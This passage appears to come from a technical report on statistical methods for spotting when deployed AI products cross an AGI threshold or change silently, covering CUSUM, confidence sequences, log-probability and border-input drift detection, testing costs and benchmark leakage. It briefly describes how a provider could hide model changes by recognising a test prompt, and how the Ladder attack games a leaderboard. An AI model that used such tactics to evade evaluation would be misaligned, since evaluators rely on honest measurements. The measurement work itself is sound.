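The total rises on days with 28 or more passes and falls on days with 27 or fewer, but it never drops below zero. If a system passes 24, 31, 27 and 33 items on its first four days, the totals are 0, 1.41, 1.20 and 3.43. Because of the floor at zero, the poor result on the first day has no lasting effect. Without the floor, a system that had been weak for a year would have a large negative total, which it would have to make up before an improvement could register.

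The tester sets the limit, *b*, by deciding how often to accept a false alarm. The average time to a false alarm is at least *e*^*b* days. If the laboratory accepts about one false alarm a year over 100 systems, each system may raise one every 36,500 days on average, so *b* is the natural log of 36,500, or about 10.5.

The delay depends on how fast the total rises after a real improvement. At 60% the system passes 30 items on an average day, which adds 1.007. Reaching 10.5 then takes about

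10.5 / 1.007 ≈ 10.4 days

so CUSUM detects the rise from 50% to 60% in about ten days.

For a fair comparison with the one-day rule, both have to meet the same standard. An expected 0.05 false alarms a year over all 100 systems requires a limit of 13.5. These are the approximate average delays, in days, for rises of different sizes from 50%:

| New pass rate | One-day rule (at least 42 of 50) | CUSUM (limit 13.5) |
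|---|---|---|
| 60% | 4,300 | 13 |
| 70% | 55 | 5 |
| 80% | 3 | 3 |

Both rules detect a jump to 80% within days, so CUSUM has no advantage there, but it detects the smallest rise over 300 times as fast. Halme and Koivunen report that no procedure with the same average time to a false alarm has a shorter worst-case average delay than CUSUM, provided that the days are independent and the tester uses the right probabilities for before and after the change.

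In this formula, the limit grows only with the logarithm of the time between false alarms, so making them ten times rarer adds 2.3 days to the delay. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. With the same 50 items a day and one false alarm a year, a CUSUM designed for a rise from 50% to 55% takes about 42 days to detect it, four times as long as for a rise twice the size.

CUSUM was designed to detect changes, but here it tests whether a system's performance is above a fixed level. The formula compares performance with the 50% threshold for AGI, not with the system's past results, so a system already at 60% on the first day of testing would also raise an alarm.

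### Intervals that allow repeated looks

Many people will check a table of scores with 95% intervals every morning and announce a crossing on the first day that an interval lies wholly above the threshold. An ordinary interval doesn't justify this, because its 95% applies to one look at a time fixed in advance. Khosravi and Huo (2026), in *Rank Confidence Sequences*, simulated six equally good models and inspected the results 200 times in each simulation, using methods that should be wrong in 5% of cases. In 30% to 51% of the simulations, depending on the method, at least one look led to a false statement about which models were better.

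A confidence sequence solves this problem. It is a series of intervals, one for each look, with at most a 5% chance that any of them misses the true value. According to *Time-uniform, nonparametric, nonasymptotic confidence sequences* (2018), an experimenter may stop at any time and for any reason without weakening this guarantee. However, each interval is wider than an ordinary confidence interval.

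One way to build a confidence sequence is to imagine a gambler betting against a hypothesis. *Claims, Designs, and Guarantees* (2026), a review of statistical practice, describes the evidence against the hypothesis as the gambler's winnings in a game that would be fair if the hypothesis were true. Suppose the hypothesis is that the system's pass rate is at most 50%. The gambler starts with one dollar and, before each item, bets a fifth of his money at even odds that the system will pass. A pass multiplies his money by 1.2 and a failure by 0.8. If the hypothesis is true, the bets don't favour him, and his chance of reaching $20 is at most one in 20, however long he plays. If he reaches it, the tester can reject the hypothesis at the 5% level.

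If a system passes 60% of items and is tested on 50 items a day, the gambler's money typically grows by a factor of 2.7 a day and reaches $20 in about three days. With 100 systems, the laboratory can keep the overall chance of a false alarm at 5% by requiring each gambler to reach $2,000, which takes about seven and a half days. *Game-theoretic statistics and safe anytime-valid inference* (2022) explains how the tester can get an interval instead of a verdict by running a separate game against every possible pass rate. The interval contains the rates for which the gambler has not yet reached the required sum.

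This method is faster than CUSUM, and its 5% chance of a false alarm covers all future years, but it assumes that the pass rate stays the same. Each pass or failure changes the logarithm of the gambler's money by the same amount that CUSUM adds to its total, log 1.2 or log 0.8, but the logarithm has no floor at zero. If the system spends 30 days at 50% before an update lifts it to 60%, he will have lost almost everything by then and will need about 33 more days to reach $20.

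Confidence sequences are therefore best for a fixed version of a system, tracked from the day of its release, while CUSUM is better for a product that may change without notice. A laboratory can start a new sequence with each release, but it then has to divide the year's 5% chance of a false alarm among them. With ten releases a year, each sequence would get 0.5%, so each gambler would need $200 instead of $20.

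### Limiting the share of false alarms

Keeping the chance of even one false alarm at 5% makes sense if an alarm would lead to a public announcement that AGI has arrived. It is needlessly strict if alarms only produce a list of systems for experts to examine, because the experts may not mind if one in ten entries is wrong. The false discovery rate is the expected share of alarms that are false, counted as zero when there are no alarms.

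The standard way to control it is the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure. For each system, the tester calculates a *p*-value, the probability of a score at least that high if the system were exactly at the threshold. The tester then sorts the *m* systems from the smallest *p*-value to the largest and finds the largest *k* for which the *k*th *p*-value is at most

*k* × *q* / *m*

where *q* is the false discovery rate the tester accepts. The first *k* systems go on the list.

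With 100 systems and *q* at 10%, the only system on a list of one needs a *p*-value of at most 0.1%, but each system on a list of 20 needs at most 2%. In the example with 50 items, this lowers the required score from about 72% to about 65%. The required score is lower for the longer list because 20 high scores on one day are unlikely to be mostly luck. If a new generation of models improves many products at once, this procedure finds more of them than a Bonferroni correction would.

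Dandapanthula and Ramdas (2025), in *Multiple testing in multi-stream sequential change detection*, prove that any monitoring procedure with a finite average time to its first false alarm has a worst-case false discovery rate of 100%. The worst case occurs when no system ever crosses the AGI threshold, so every alarm is false. Making alarms rarer might delay the first one by 10,000 days, but it would still be false. This is a serious weakness for detecting AGI, because for anyone who believes that AGI is far off, the worst case is the actual situation.

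Dandapanthula and Ramdas propose limiting the error relative to how long the monitoring lasts, which they call "error over patience". If a laboratory expects to monitor for a year and accepts a false discovery rate of 10% over that time, it sets the limit at 0.1/365 per day. At that limit, the rate could reach 20% over two years. The procedure also guarantees an average of at least 3,650 days before the first alarm if no system ever crosses the threshold. This is less misleading than a fixed 10% limit because it makes clear that the guarantee weakens the longer users wait for an alarm.

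### Reused items, shared models and gradual change

The ten-day delay assumes 50 fresh items every day. If the laboratory instead runs the same 50 items all year, the choice of items shifts the long-run score of a system exactly at the threshold, with a standard deviation of 5.7 points. About 16 in 100 such systems will therefore have a long-run score of 55.7% or more on those items. The CUSUM total drifts upwards when the long-run score is above 55%, so these systems will eventually trigger a false alarm. At 55.7%, this takes a little over two months on average, instead of the intended hundred years.

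When tests are reused, a system that keeps notes from one day's test may do better on the next without having become more capable. Xie (2026), in *Sequential Statistical Inference for Large Language Models*, argues that testers should treat a deployed system's output as a sequence of dependent events, because earlier exchanges, tools and users' reactions all influence later ones. The usual guarantees against false alarms may then not hold. Starting each test with an empty memory removes the most obvious link between days, but the system tested is then slightly different from the one people use.

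The 100 systems are not independent of each other either. Many products run on the same few models, and the laboratory may give them all the same items. This leaves the expected number of false alarms unchanged but makes them cluster. If 20 products share a model and the day's items happen to suit it, all 20 may raise an alarm together. Those 20 alarms may be worth little more than one, though they would look like overwhelming evidence to a newspaper. A Bonferroni correction remains valid but is stricter than necessary. The ordinary Benjamini–Hochberg procedure can fail under some kinds of dependence. Dandapanthula and Ramdas use measures of evidence related to the gambler's winnings, which remain valid when systems depend on each other, provided that each measure allows for what the tester has seen of the other systems.

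CUSUM also assumes that ability jumps from one level to another on a particular day. A product update can cause such a jump, but the best systems as a group may improve more steadily. If a pass rate climbs from 50% to 60% by a tenth of a point a day, the total does not tend to rise until the rate passes 55%, on about the 50th day. A system that settles at 54% is above the threshold, yet CUSUM may take years to raise an alarm. The tester could design the procedure for a smaller rise, but would then detect large ones later. The laboratory has to decide how far above the threshold a system must be before a delay matters, and accept slow detection below that point.

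### "Shown to be above" or "cannot be ruled out"

All the rules so far raise an alarm when the evidence shows that a system is above the threshold. The opposite rule raises one unless the evidence shows that the system is below it. With 50 items, a threshold of 50% and a 5% significance level, the earlier rules raise an alarm at scores above about 62%, and the opposite rule does so at scores above about 38%. A score between these two cutoffs is not enough to conclude that the system is above or below the threshold.

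A small or noisy test rarely raises an alarm under the "shown to be above" rule, so a developer who doesn't want an alarm has no reason to pay for a better test. Under the "cannot be ruled out" rule, the same test tends to raise an alarm, and the developer can clear the system only by testing it more thoroughly. This is a strong reason to prefer the "cannot be ruled out" rule when a missed crossing would be dangerous and the developer controls the testing.

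But with a small test, that rule is almost useless as a daily alarm. It would flag a system with a true pass rate of 40% on about 59% of days, and a system with a true pass rate of 30% on about 10% of days, so people would soon ignore it. With 500 items, it would flag the 40% system on only about 0.2% of days.

An AGI detector could report "above", "below" or "not yet known", so that people don't treat a lack of proof as proof that a system falls short. *Optimal Labelling Designs for Sequential Decisions on Language Model Updates* (Zhou, Xie and Liu, 2026) proposes a similar procedure for deciding whether an update made a model better or worse by more than a set tolerance, or did neither. It returns "neither" only when the data rule out both a meaningful gain and a meaningful loss. Until the evidence supports one of the three answers, the procedure collects more human judgments, and the chance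 of a wrong answer stays below the chosen level whenever the tester stops.

The two rules can also work in sequence. A weak signal from the daily test can trigger a larger test, and only the larger test can trigger a declaration. Suppose every system that scores above 62% on its 50 daily items takes a second test of 500 new items, and the laboratory declares a crossing only if the system passes at the 0.1% level, which requires a score of about 57%. If all 100 systems are exactly at the threshold, the 1,825 first-stage alarms a year lead to only about two false declarations. A system that rises to 60% passes the second test 92% of the time, so the average delay is less than three days.

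The laboratory would run about five of these larger tests a day, which adds 2,500 items to the 5,000 it already uses. The scheme is then faster than CUSUM for a comparable number of false alarms, but it needs 50% more items, and the supply of good fresh items is limited. The second stage also protects against a system passing only because the daily items happened to suit it, since the larger test uses new items. Trackers that look for declines, such as Marginlab's for Claude Code, could use the same two stages to confirm a drop in scores.

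The right trigger also depends on what happens after the alarm. The "shown to be above" rule suits a contract, because the parties can probably accept a late answer. A government could use "cannot be ruled out" for steps that are cheap and easy to reverse, such as ordering an independent test or asking the developer for its records. It could reserve more drastic steps, such as restricting a product, for systems that meet the stricter "shown to be above" rule.

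## Detecting that a deployed system has changed

Companies often change their products without telling anyone, so testers need their own way to detect changes. Testers who know when a product changed can retest it immediately and start a new record of its scores.

### How a product changes under the same name

A company can train a model a little further without changing the model's name. It can also quantize the model, which means compressing it by storing each of its numbers less precisely. This makes the model cheaper to run but can make it less accurate. The company might also switch to a smaller model at busy times.

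The software around the model can change too, including its instructions, tools, memory and default amount of reasoning. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* mentions three occasions in 2025 when xAI's chatbot Grok ran on the social network X with altered instructions. At the time, two were attributed to rogue employees and the third to a bad update.

A deployed system can change without anyone intending it. Anthropic's *A postmortem of three recent issues* (2025) describes three faults in the systems that run Claude. On 5 August 2025, about 0.8% of requests for Claude Sonnet 4 began going to servers configured for much longer texts. A routine change to how Anthropic distributed requests among servers then increased that share, which reached 16% in the worst hour of 31 August. Follow-up requests tended to go to the same server, so some users got a run of bad answers while others noticed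 nothing. Two more faults began in late August. One occasionally put Thai or Chinese characters into English answers, and the other could make the model discard the most probable next token.

Users had been complaining about Claude since early August, but Anthropic could not at first distinguish these reports from the usual complaints. Its tests missed the decline in quality, partly because Claude often recovers from isolated mistakes. Anthropic admitted it had relied too heavily on noisy evaluations and promised to test continuously on the systems that serve its users. It denied ever lowering quality because of demand or the time of day.

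Faults that affect only some requests are hard to see in an average. Suppose the council's assistant, Clerk, normally completes 83% of its tasks, and a fault halves its chance of success on 16% of them. Its average falls to 76.4%, which is within the ordinary variation of a daily 100-task test. If the fault affects only 0.8% of tasks, the average falls to 82.7%, and even a year of daily tests might not reveal it.

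### Repeating the same test every day

Marginlab built its tracker of Claude Code in response to Anthropic's postmortem. Every day it runs 50 SWE-Bench Pro tasks in Claude Code itself, without adding a harness of its own, so it tests roughly what a customer would use. *Marginlab Tracks Claude Code Opus 4.6 Drift* gives the change in the pass rate that the tracker needs before it calls a result statistically significant at the 5% level:

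| Period | Runs | Change needed |
|---|---|---|
| Day | 50 | 13.8 percentage points |
| Week | 350 | 4.8 points |
| Month | 1,400 | 2.3 points |

The tracker can therefore catch a collapse within a day, but a small decline may take a month to show.

In early 2026 the tracker showed a statistically significant drop of about four points over the previous month, according to a post on the technology forum Hacker News that frontpage reproduces. Marginlab reported a baseline of 58% and a pass rate of 54% over 655 runs. If the baseline is exact, a drop over 655 runs must exceed 3.8 points to be significant, so this one was barely significant. If the baseline came from another 655 runs, it would have its own sampling error, and the drop would have to exceed 5.4 points.

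These calculations assume that each run uses a new random sample of tasks. If the tracker repeats the same tasks, the calculations overstate the noise, because the effect of which tasks were chosen cancels out when runs are compared. If results vary between runs as much as they do for other programming agents, comparing each task with its own history would lower the daily threshold from about 14 points to about 8, given a well-measured baseline. The four-point fall may therefore be better evidence than the simple calculation suggests.

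Marginlab always uses the latest release of Claude Code, as Feedbagel notes, so the harness can change along with the model. A lower score shows that the model and harness together did worse on these tasks, but it can't show that Anthropic altered the model.

A co-author of the original SWE-bench recommended running 300 tasks five or ten times a day and averaging the results. Even five rounds would give 1,500 runs a day, more than Marginlab collects in a month. One user in the discussion that frontpage reproduces suspected that answers got worse when the United States woke up. Several rounds a day would help test this, which a tracker that runs once a day can't do.

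DailyBench tested five models four times a day on a version of HELM Lite, a collection of language tasks. It accessed the models through their APIs, so unlike Marginlab, it could not have detected a change confined to a product such as Claude Code. According to *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs*, DailyBench closed after 40 days because it cost $5 a day.

### Watching the probabilities of one token

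A cheaper approach is to monitor the model's token probabilities instead of the quality of its answers. Before a language model produces a token, it calculates a probability for every token it could produce. Some APIs return the logarithms of the highest probabilities along with the answer. Almost any change to the model's weights shifts these values slightly, even when the answer stays the same.

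The method in *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* sends the single letter "x" and asks for one token in return. The probabilities vary a little between identical requests, because other customers' requests and the choice of computer chip affect the arithmetic. The tester therefore collects several responses from each of two periods and averages the log probability of each token. For *m* tokens with averages *a*₁ to *a*ₘ in the first period and *b*₁ to *b*ₘ in the second, the difference is

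*S* = (|*a*₁ − *b*₁| + … + |*a*ₘ − *b*ₘ|) / *m*

Suppose three tokens have averages of −0.5, −1.5 and −3.0 on Monday, and −0.6, −1.3 and −3.3 on Tuesday. The gaps are 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, so *S* is 0.2. To test whether this could be chance, the tester mixes the responses from both days, then repeatedly splits them at random into two groups and recalculates *S* each time. If one random split in 100 gives a value of at least 0.2, the *p*-value is 1%.

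The researchers tested the method on 290 altered versions of five open models. They had trained some versions slightly further, removed part of the weights from others, and added random noise to the rest. They compared it with two methods that examine the model's answers. One asks 100 multiple-choice algebra questions, and the other compares samples of longer text. In this table, accuracy is the chance that a method gives a changed model a higher reading than an unchanged one, so guessing would score 0.5. The cost is for a year of hourly checks at the prices of OpenAI's GPT-4.1:

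| Method | Accuracy | Cost per year |
|---|---|---|
| Log probabilities of one token | 0.915 | $0.14 |
| 100 algebra questions | 0.878 | $332 |
| Samples of longer text | 0.670 | $146 |

The one-token method could detect a model that had been trained on a single extra conversation. The algebra questions were nearly as accurate overall, and the two methods' uncertainty ranges overlap, so the one-token method's main advantage is its lower price.

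The researchers checked 189 commercial access points every hour for more than four months, comparing each 24 hours with the previous 24. They reported a change only when *S* was both above 1.0 and far outside its usual range. A gap of 1.0 means that a token's probability has risen or fallen by a factor of about 2.7. They found 37 suspected changes at 29 access points. All but three involved models with public weights, which customers might expect to stay the same. They found none at OpenAI's 19 access points.

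Nobody has confirmed these 37 changes. When the researchers asked providers about earlier suspected changes, xAI and Fireworks did not reply. Lambda and Nebius would not give details, although Nebius said it made changes regularly.

The method works only where a provider reveals probabilities. On OpenRouter, a service that connects customers to many providers, 23% of the reachable access points revealed them. A provider that wanted to hide a change could also recognise the test prompt, the letter "x", and return a stored response. Testers could vary their prompts to make this harder.

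### When the interface returns only text

*Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs* (Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues, 2026) presents a method that works almost as well without access to any probabilities. It searches for prompts, called border inputs, for which a model is about equally likely to produce either of two first tokens.

A model gives every token a score, and the temperature setting determines how strongly it favours the highest one. If the top two tokens are far ahead of the rest, the chance of getting the first is

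P(first) = 1 / (1 + *e*^(−*d*/*T*))

where *d* is its lead over the second and *T* is the temperature. At a tie, *d* is zero and each token appears half the time. Suppose a small change to the model gives the first token a lead of 0.01. At a temperature of 1, its share rises only to 50.2%, which nobody would notice. At a temperature of 0.001, it rises to 99.995%, so the second token practically disappears. A prompt without a tie is useless at this temperature, because the same token would win before and after the change.

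Exact ties should almost never occur in theory, but computers round numbers, and small variations between requests can tip a near-tie either way. Chauvin and colleagues find prompts with these near-ties, called border inputs, by sending many very short inputs three times each at temperature zero and keeping those that produce more than one answer. A prompt with two equally likely answers passes this screening 75% of the time. They found at least one border input at 78% of 131 access points.

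To set up monitoring, the tester selects five border inputs and sends each one 50 times to record how often each token appears. In each later check, the tester sends each input three times. For each input, the tester adds up the absolute differences between the old and new shares of each token, then halves the total to get a distance. If an input used to give "red" and "blue" equally often and now gives "red" three times, the distance is 0.5. If it now gives "green" three times, the distance is 1.

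With only three answers per check, an unchanged prompt with two equally likely tokens will give the same token all three times in a quarter of checks. If the five prompts are independent, the chance that all of them do so at once is only about one in 1,000. Chauvin and colleagues also counted a change only when the average distance stayed below 0.5 for at least four days and then above it for at least four. This makes a false alarm by chance very unlikely, but confirming a change takes at least four days.

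On altered versions of nine open models, the method reached an accuracy of 0.9 for about $2.20 a year, on the same measure and at the same prices as before. The best text-only rival cost $67 to reach 0.88. In a live trial, Chauvin and colleagues watched 53 access points once a day for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. They directly confirmed one of them from a provider's public changelog. The trial covered mostly cheap models, so it is weak evidence of how well the method would work on the most capable ones. The method fails when a model reasons before it answers and the provider hides the reasoning, because the tester can't see the first token.

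### A change is not a gain in ability

Neither method measures ability. One alarm in the hourly study appears to have come from a superficial change in how the provider converted tokens into text, because the tokens changed but their probabilities did not. Further training on one conversation can also trigger an alarm, but it would hardly make a model more capable.

The size of the shift is also a poor guide to whether a model's abilities have changed. A model might show a large shift just because it has become more likely to begin with "Hello", while one that has learned to check its calculations might respond to the prompt "x" almost as before. Testers who raise the alarm limit to filter out trivial changes could therefore miss important ones too.

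A product can gain ability while its model stays the same. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol scored almost three times as high on the public ARC-AGI-3 games once OpenAI switched on retained reasoning and compaction. A one-token test of the model would not have detected this change, because neither setting affects the first token of a new conversation.

### A cheap check that triggers a full assessment

These methods are still useful for deciding when to run a proper test. *Log Probability Tracking of LLM APIs* recommends using them this way, with alerts that lead to more thorough investigations. For a detector of AGI, the design could have two stages:

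1. **A daily check.** On the day of the first full assessment, the laboratory records the model's responses to the short prompts, along with the product's version, tools and settings. It repeats the prompts every day and looks for changes in the rest of the record.
2. **A full assessment.** If a difference persists, the laboratory tests the whole product on fresh tasks and compares the result with the threshold for AGI. It then makes a new record for later checks.

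The daily check should compare each day with the original record as well as with the day before. Suppose a provider moves 5% of its traffic to a new model each day for 20 days, and the complete switch would give an *S* of 4. *S* rises by only 0.2 a day, so a rule that compares neighbouring days with a limit of 1.0 never raises an alarm. A rule that compares each day with the original record raises one on the sixth day, when *S* passes 1.0.

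This design would need far fewer full assessments than testing every system daily. The hourly study found 0.86 suspected changes per access point per year. At that rate, 100 systems would need 86 full assessments a year, compared with 36,500 under daily testing. At the higher rate in the 23-day trial, they would need about 240. Both estimates leave out changes to the product around the model.

This design would catch the confirmed change in the trial by Chauvin and colleagues. On 29 January 2026, the provider Together AI began sending requests for the model Mistral-7B-Instruct-v0.3 to Ministral-3-14B-Instruct-2512, which has about twice as many parameters. A customer's program could keep requesting the old model by name and receive answers from the new one. The prompts that had been evenly balanced for the old model were not balanced for the new one, so the distance rose above 0.5 and stayed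 there. After four days, the laboratory would start a full assessment, which might well find that the larger, newer model has higher ability. The laboratory would also have to search for new border inputs, because those of one model rarely work for another.

Claude Code provides a case that the daily prompts would miss. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traces complaints from the spring of 2026 to three changes in the product:

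- On 4 March, Anthropic lowered the default reasoning effort from high to medium. It reversed this on 7 April.
- On 26 March, it released an update that was meant to clear old reasoning once, when a user returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug cleared it again at every later turn, and Claude became forgetful and repetitive. Anthropic fixed this on 10 April.
- On 16 April, it told the model to keep its final answers to 100 words or fewer unless a task needed more detail. One evaluation later showed a 3% drop, and Anthropic removed the instruction on 20 April.

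The programming interface was unaffected, so a laboratory that sent its prompts there would have seen no change in the responses. Running tasks in Claude Code itself, as Marginlab does, would have been a better check but might still have missed two of the changes. The reasoning bug appeared only in sessions that had been idle for over an hour, so a tracker that starts each task in a new session would not trigger it. The length instruction lasted four days, long enough for about 200 runs, so scores would have had to fall by about seven points for the drop to stand out.

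All three changes made Claude Code worse, but an improvement could go undetected in the same way. If a company fixed a fault like this one, or gave its product a better memory, the product would become more capable but its results on the daily prompts would not change.

Recording the product's version would help, but a new version can't be the only trigger for reassessment. Claude Code went from version 2.1.101 on 10 April to 2.1.116 on 20 April, so fully assessing every release could mean more than one assessment a day. A new version could instead trigger a shorter test of the abilities the product lacked last time, including a task that the tester leaves for two hours and then resumes. New tools, longer memory or a higher reasoning setting would justify an immediate full assessment.

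Online services can also change without a new version number, and no set of short tests covers everything. If the first stage detects 80% of the changes that raise ability, a laboratory that runs its full assessment only after a detection will miss the other 20%, however good that assessment is. It therefore also needs to run some full assessments on a fixed schedule.

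## How often to test: cost, worn-out tests and intervals

Full assessments on a fixed schedule catch changes that cheaper checks miss, but each one takes money and labour and makes the test questions a little less secret. These drawbacks determine whether a laboratory can test every day or only a few times a year.

### What one run costs

Agents that work through many steps are expensive to test. *Holistic Agent Leaderboard* (Kapoor and Stroebl, 2025) ran nine models on nine benchmarks of programming, web browsing, science and customer service. The 21,730 attempts cost about $40,000, or just under $2 each. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (Ndzomga, 2026) analysed the leaderboard's records and found that the median run of 50 programming tasks cost $163. The price per task ranged from 8 cents to $32, depending on the model and harness. Testing one agent on all the benchmarks selected for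 the analysis typically cost about $800.

Other recent tests cost more. *ResearchGym* (2026) tests agents on AI research, and *Video2World* (2026) tests them on building interactive models of scenes from video. *EarlyEval* (2026) gives prices for several programming benchmarks, including one with images in its tasks.

| Test | Price of one run |
|---|---|
| 50 tasks from SWE-bench Verified, median agent | $163 |
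| ResearchGym | Over $300 in model fees, plus about $360 for computing |
| Video2World, GPT-6 Astra | About $1,300 |
| SWE-bench Multimodal, most expensive of three models | Over $2,200 |
| Video2World, Claude Fable 5.1 | About $3,100 |
| ARC-AGI-3, GPT-6 Astra | $17,332 to $49,791 |

Published test costs can be badly wrong. *Beyond Leaderboard Ranks* (2026) recalculated the cost of one 50-task run from the amount of text the model had processed and got $41.76, while the leaderboard gave $489.29. The difference came from how the leaderboard counted cached text, which a provider has already processed and charges less for.

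*The Price of Progress* (Gundlach, Lynch and colleagues, 2025) combined benchmark results with price records from April 2024 to November 2025. The price of reaching a given score fell by a factor of 5 to 10 a year. But the cost of testing the best available model rose by a factor of 3 to 18 a year, because the best models were larger and did more reasoning before they answered. The second estimate is rough, since it depends on only five to seven record-setting models for each benchmark.

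The first system to cross a fixed AGI threshold will probably be one of these expensive record-setters. Other systems may reach the same score a year later for a fifth or a tenth of the price, but the detector should already have flagged the first crossing by then.

One system can cost more than another without scoring higher. Artificial Analysis (2026) gave Astra and Claude Fable 5.1 the same score on its Intelligence Index, which combines several benchmarks, but Astra cost $3.26 per task and Fable 5.1 cost $7.63.

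### A year's bill for 100 systems

The table shows what it would cost to test 100 systems for a year at three of these prices, if each system has ten releases a year:

| Test | Daily | Weekly | At each release |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 programming tasks ($163) | $5.9 million | $850,000 | $163,000 |
| Ndzomga's set of agent benchmarks ($800) | $29 million | $4.2 million | $800,000 |
| ARC-AGI-3 at Astra's lowest price ($17,332) | $633 million | $90 million | $17 million |

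A large AI company could afford any figure in the first two rows, but a university or a small nonprofit could not afford most of them. None of the three tests covers everything that AGI requires, so a full assessment would cost more. But many of the 100 products would run on smaller models that cost much less than Astra.

The $29 million bill would also grow to between $88 million and $526 million after a year if all 100 systems were always among the best available and their costs rose as Gundlach and colleagues found.

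Testing through an ordinary subscription can be far cheaper than paying per request, as developers do. Marginlab's 50 daily tasks would cost roughly $100 to $150 a day at per-request prices, so it uses a $200-a-month subscription. However, subscriptions have usage limits, and a company could stop testers from using them.

### Tests that need people

Computers can grade the ARC-AGI-3 games, mathematics problems with a definite answer, and code that comes with automated tests. Realistic work is harder to grade, so GDPval and the Remote Labor Index rely on human judges.

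Suppose 100 systems each produce 50 pieces of work a day, and a judge needs half an hour for each piece. Judging them all would take 2,500 hours a day, or more than 300 full-time judges. If an AI grader did most of the judging and people checked one piece in 20, the laboratory would still need 16 judges. It could not rely on the AI grader alone, because automated grading can pass a lot of work that experts would reject, as METR found with software repairs.

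Some tests take longer than a day. Ng's proposed test lasts several days, and a good test of long-term planning might last three weeks. A laboratory that started a new three-week test of each system every day would have 21 tests of each system running at once. If a system changed during a test, the result would not describe either version.

Testers don't need to repeat a human baseline every day if the tasks stay the same, because they can compare each later system with the same human results. They do need a new baseline when they add tasks. ARC Prize paid its players $115 for a 90-minute session, plus $5 for each game they completed. Players tried about nine games per session, so each attempt cost roughly $13 before bonuses. If ten people tried each new task at that price, a laboratory that introduced 50 new tasks a day would spend about $2.3 million a year on its human baseline.

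### How each run exposes the questions

Testing a commercial model usually requires sending the questions to the company that runs it. ARC Prize requires companies to agree not to retain its semi-private tasks, but acknowledges that some may leak over time. It therefore releases a new version of its benchmark roughly once a year. It also doesn't test every system, citing cost, staff time and the need to limit exposure.

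Daily testing greatly increases this exposure. If each run has a one in 1,000 chance of leaking the questions, the chance of at least one leak is 1% after ten runs and 31% after a year of daily runs on one system. With 100 systems tested daily, it passes 60% within ten days.

Testing a product as customers use it makes the test questions more likely to leak. ARC Prize turns off web search during its tests because a model's search queries could reveal semi-private tasks, but an assessor who wants to test the whole product has to leave search on. An ordinary subscription may also not include a promise to delete the tester's conversations. A laboratory could use its most valuable questions only under a special agreement, and test the public product with questions whose loss would matter less.

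ARC Prize looks for leaks by comparing scores on public and semi-private tasks. When systems score higher on the public tasks, which developers can train on, a narrowing gap may mean that the semi-private tasks have leaked. In ARC-AGI-3, however, the public games are harder, so a leak of the semi-private games would widen the gap.

### How a test wears out without a leak

A private test can become misleading even if no question leaks, because developers can learn from the scores. Suppose a developer tries 20 equally good versions of a product on the same 50 private questions and releases the highest scorer. If each score has a standard error of 7.1 points and the errors are independent, the released version will look about 13 points better than it is. Versions of one product tend to make similar mistakes, so the real overestimate would be smaller.

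*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a way to exploit this deliberately on a test of yes-or-no questions. The attacker submits many sheets of random answers, keeps those that score above 50%, and then answers each question the way most of the kept sheets do. Each kept sheet is slightly better than chance, and combining them adds up their small advantages. On a test of 500 questions, a year of daily submissions would raise the score from 50% to about 68% without the attacker ever seeing a question. On new questions, the attacker would still score 50%.

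Honest researchers can do something similar by accident. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) describes a simulation in which a researcher tried to predict randomly assigned labels. The researcher used a private set of 10,000 examples to choose which variables to include, and then tested the finished predictor on the same set. Its measured accuracy was over 63%, but its true accuracy was 50%.

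### Reusing a private test

Dwork and colleagues propose a "reusable holdout" that gives away less information. The tester has a public set of questions and a private set. If a system's scores on the two sets are close, the tester reports only the public score. If they differ by more than a set margin, the tester reports the private score with a little random noise added. Testing stops after a fixed number of these corrections.

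Suppose Clerk scores 86% on the council's public tasks and 84% on its private ones, and the margin is four points. The council reports 86%, and Clerk's developer learns only that the private score is close. If the private score is instead 75%, the council reports a number near 75% and has one fewer correction left. The method also adds a little noise to the margin, so the developer can't work out its exact value.

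The method's mathematical guarantee requires a huge test. If the laboratory tests 100 systems daily for a year, allows ten corrections, and wants a 95% chance that every answer is within five points of the truth, the main theorem requires about 90 million private questions. Dwork and colleagues used much looser settings in their simulation, and 10,000 examples were enough to prevent the false result of 63%. The method may therefore work well with a test of realistic size, but the guarantee would not apply.

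Blum and Hardt's Ladder is simpler. It publishes a new score only if the score beats the developer's previous best by a set margin, and otherwise repeats the previous best. A developer therefore can't learn from small differences between versions.

With *k* submissions and *n* questions, the attack with random answers can push the error of an ordinary leaderboard up in proportion to √(*k*/*n*). The Ladder's error is at most proportional to

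(log *k* / *n*)^(1/3)

If a developer makes 3,650 submissions instead of 365, the first error roughly triples, but the limit on the second rises by only about 12%. The laboratory would still need about 40,000 questions to be 95% sure that the published best score is within ten points of the truth after a year of daily submissions. *Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) shows that the number of questions needed grows with the number of accounts a participant holds, so a developer with many products on the same test could weaken the protection.

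In practice the Ladder did better than its guarantee. Blum and Hardt adapted the attack to the Ladder, which withstood it with 4,000 questions. They also applied the Ladder to 1,785 submissions from a real Kaggle competition, and it produced nearly the same ranking as the ordinary leaderboard. That competition had little overfitting to begin with, so not every reused test wears out quickly.

An AGI detector can reveal even less, because it only has to report alarms. A developer who sees "no alarm" every day can't tell which version came closest to triggering one. The laboratory can use the daily scores privately to compute a CUSUM total, then publish them after it retires the questions so that outsiders can check its work.

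### New questions of equal difficulty

A laboratory that used 50 fresh questions a day would need 18,250 a year. At that rate, the 731 public tasks in SWE-Bench Pro would last about two weeks. The laboratory could make its questions last longer by giving all 100 systems the same questions on the same day, or by drawing each day's questions from a large private pool and replacing part of the pool every month.

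New questions are rarely exactly as hard as the old ones. ARC Prize's public and semi-private sets differ in difficulty, so when ARC Prize verifies an outside submission, it accepts a gap between the two scores of up to 10 points on ARC-AGI-1 and up to 15 on ARC-AGI-3.

The Intelligence Index from Artificial Analysis shows how much revising a test can change its results. Claude Fable 5 scored 60 in June 2026 and 50 in September, after Artificial Analysis revised the index. Some of the drop may have another cause, because a backup model handled some of Fable 5's requests and may also have changed. With a threshold of 55, Fable 5 would have passed in June and failed in September. Comparisons between models also changed. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on Artificial Analysis Benchmarks* described Astra's performance on the earlier index as similar to GPT-5.6 Sol's, but Astra led by 53 to 47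 on the revised one.

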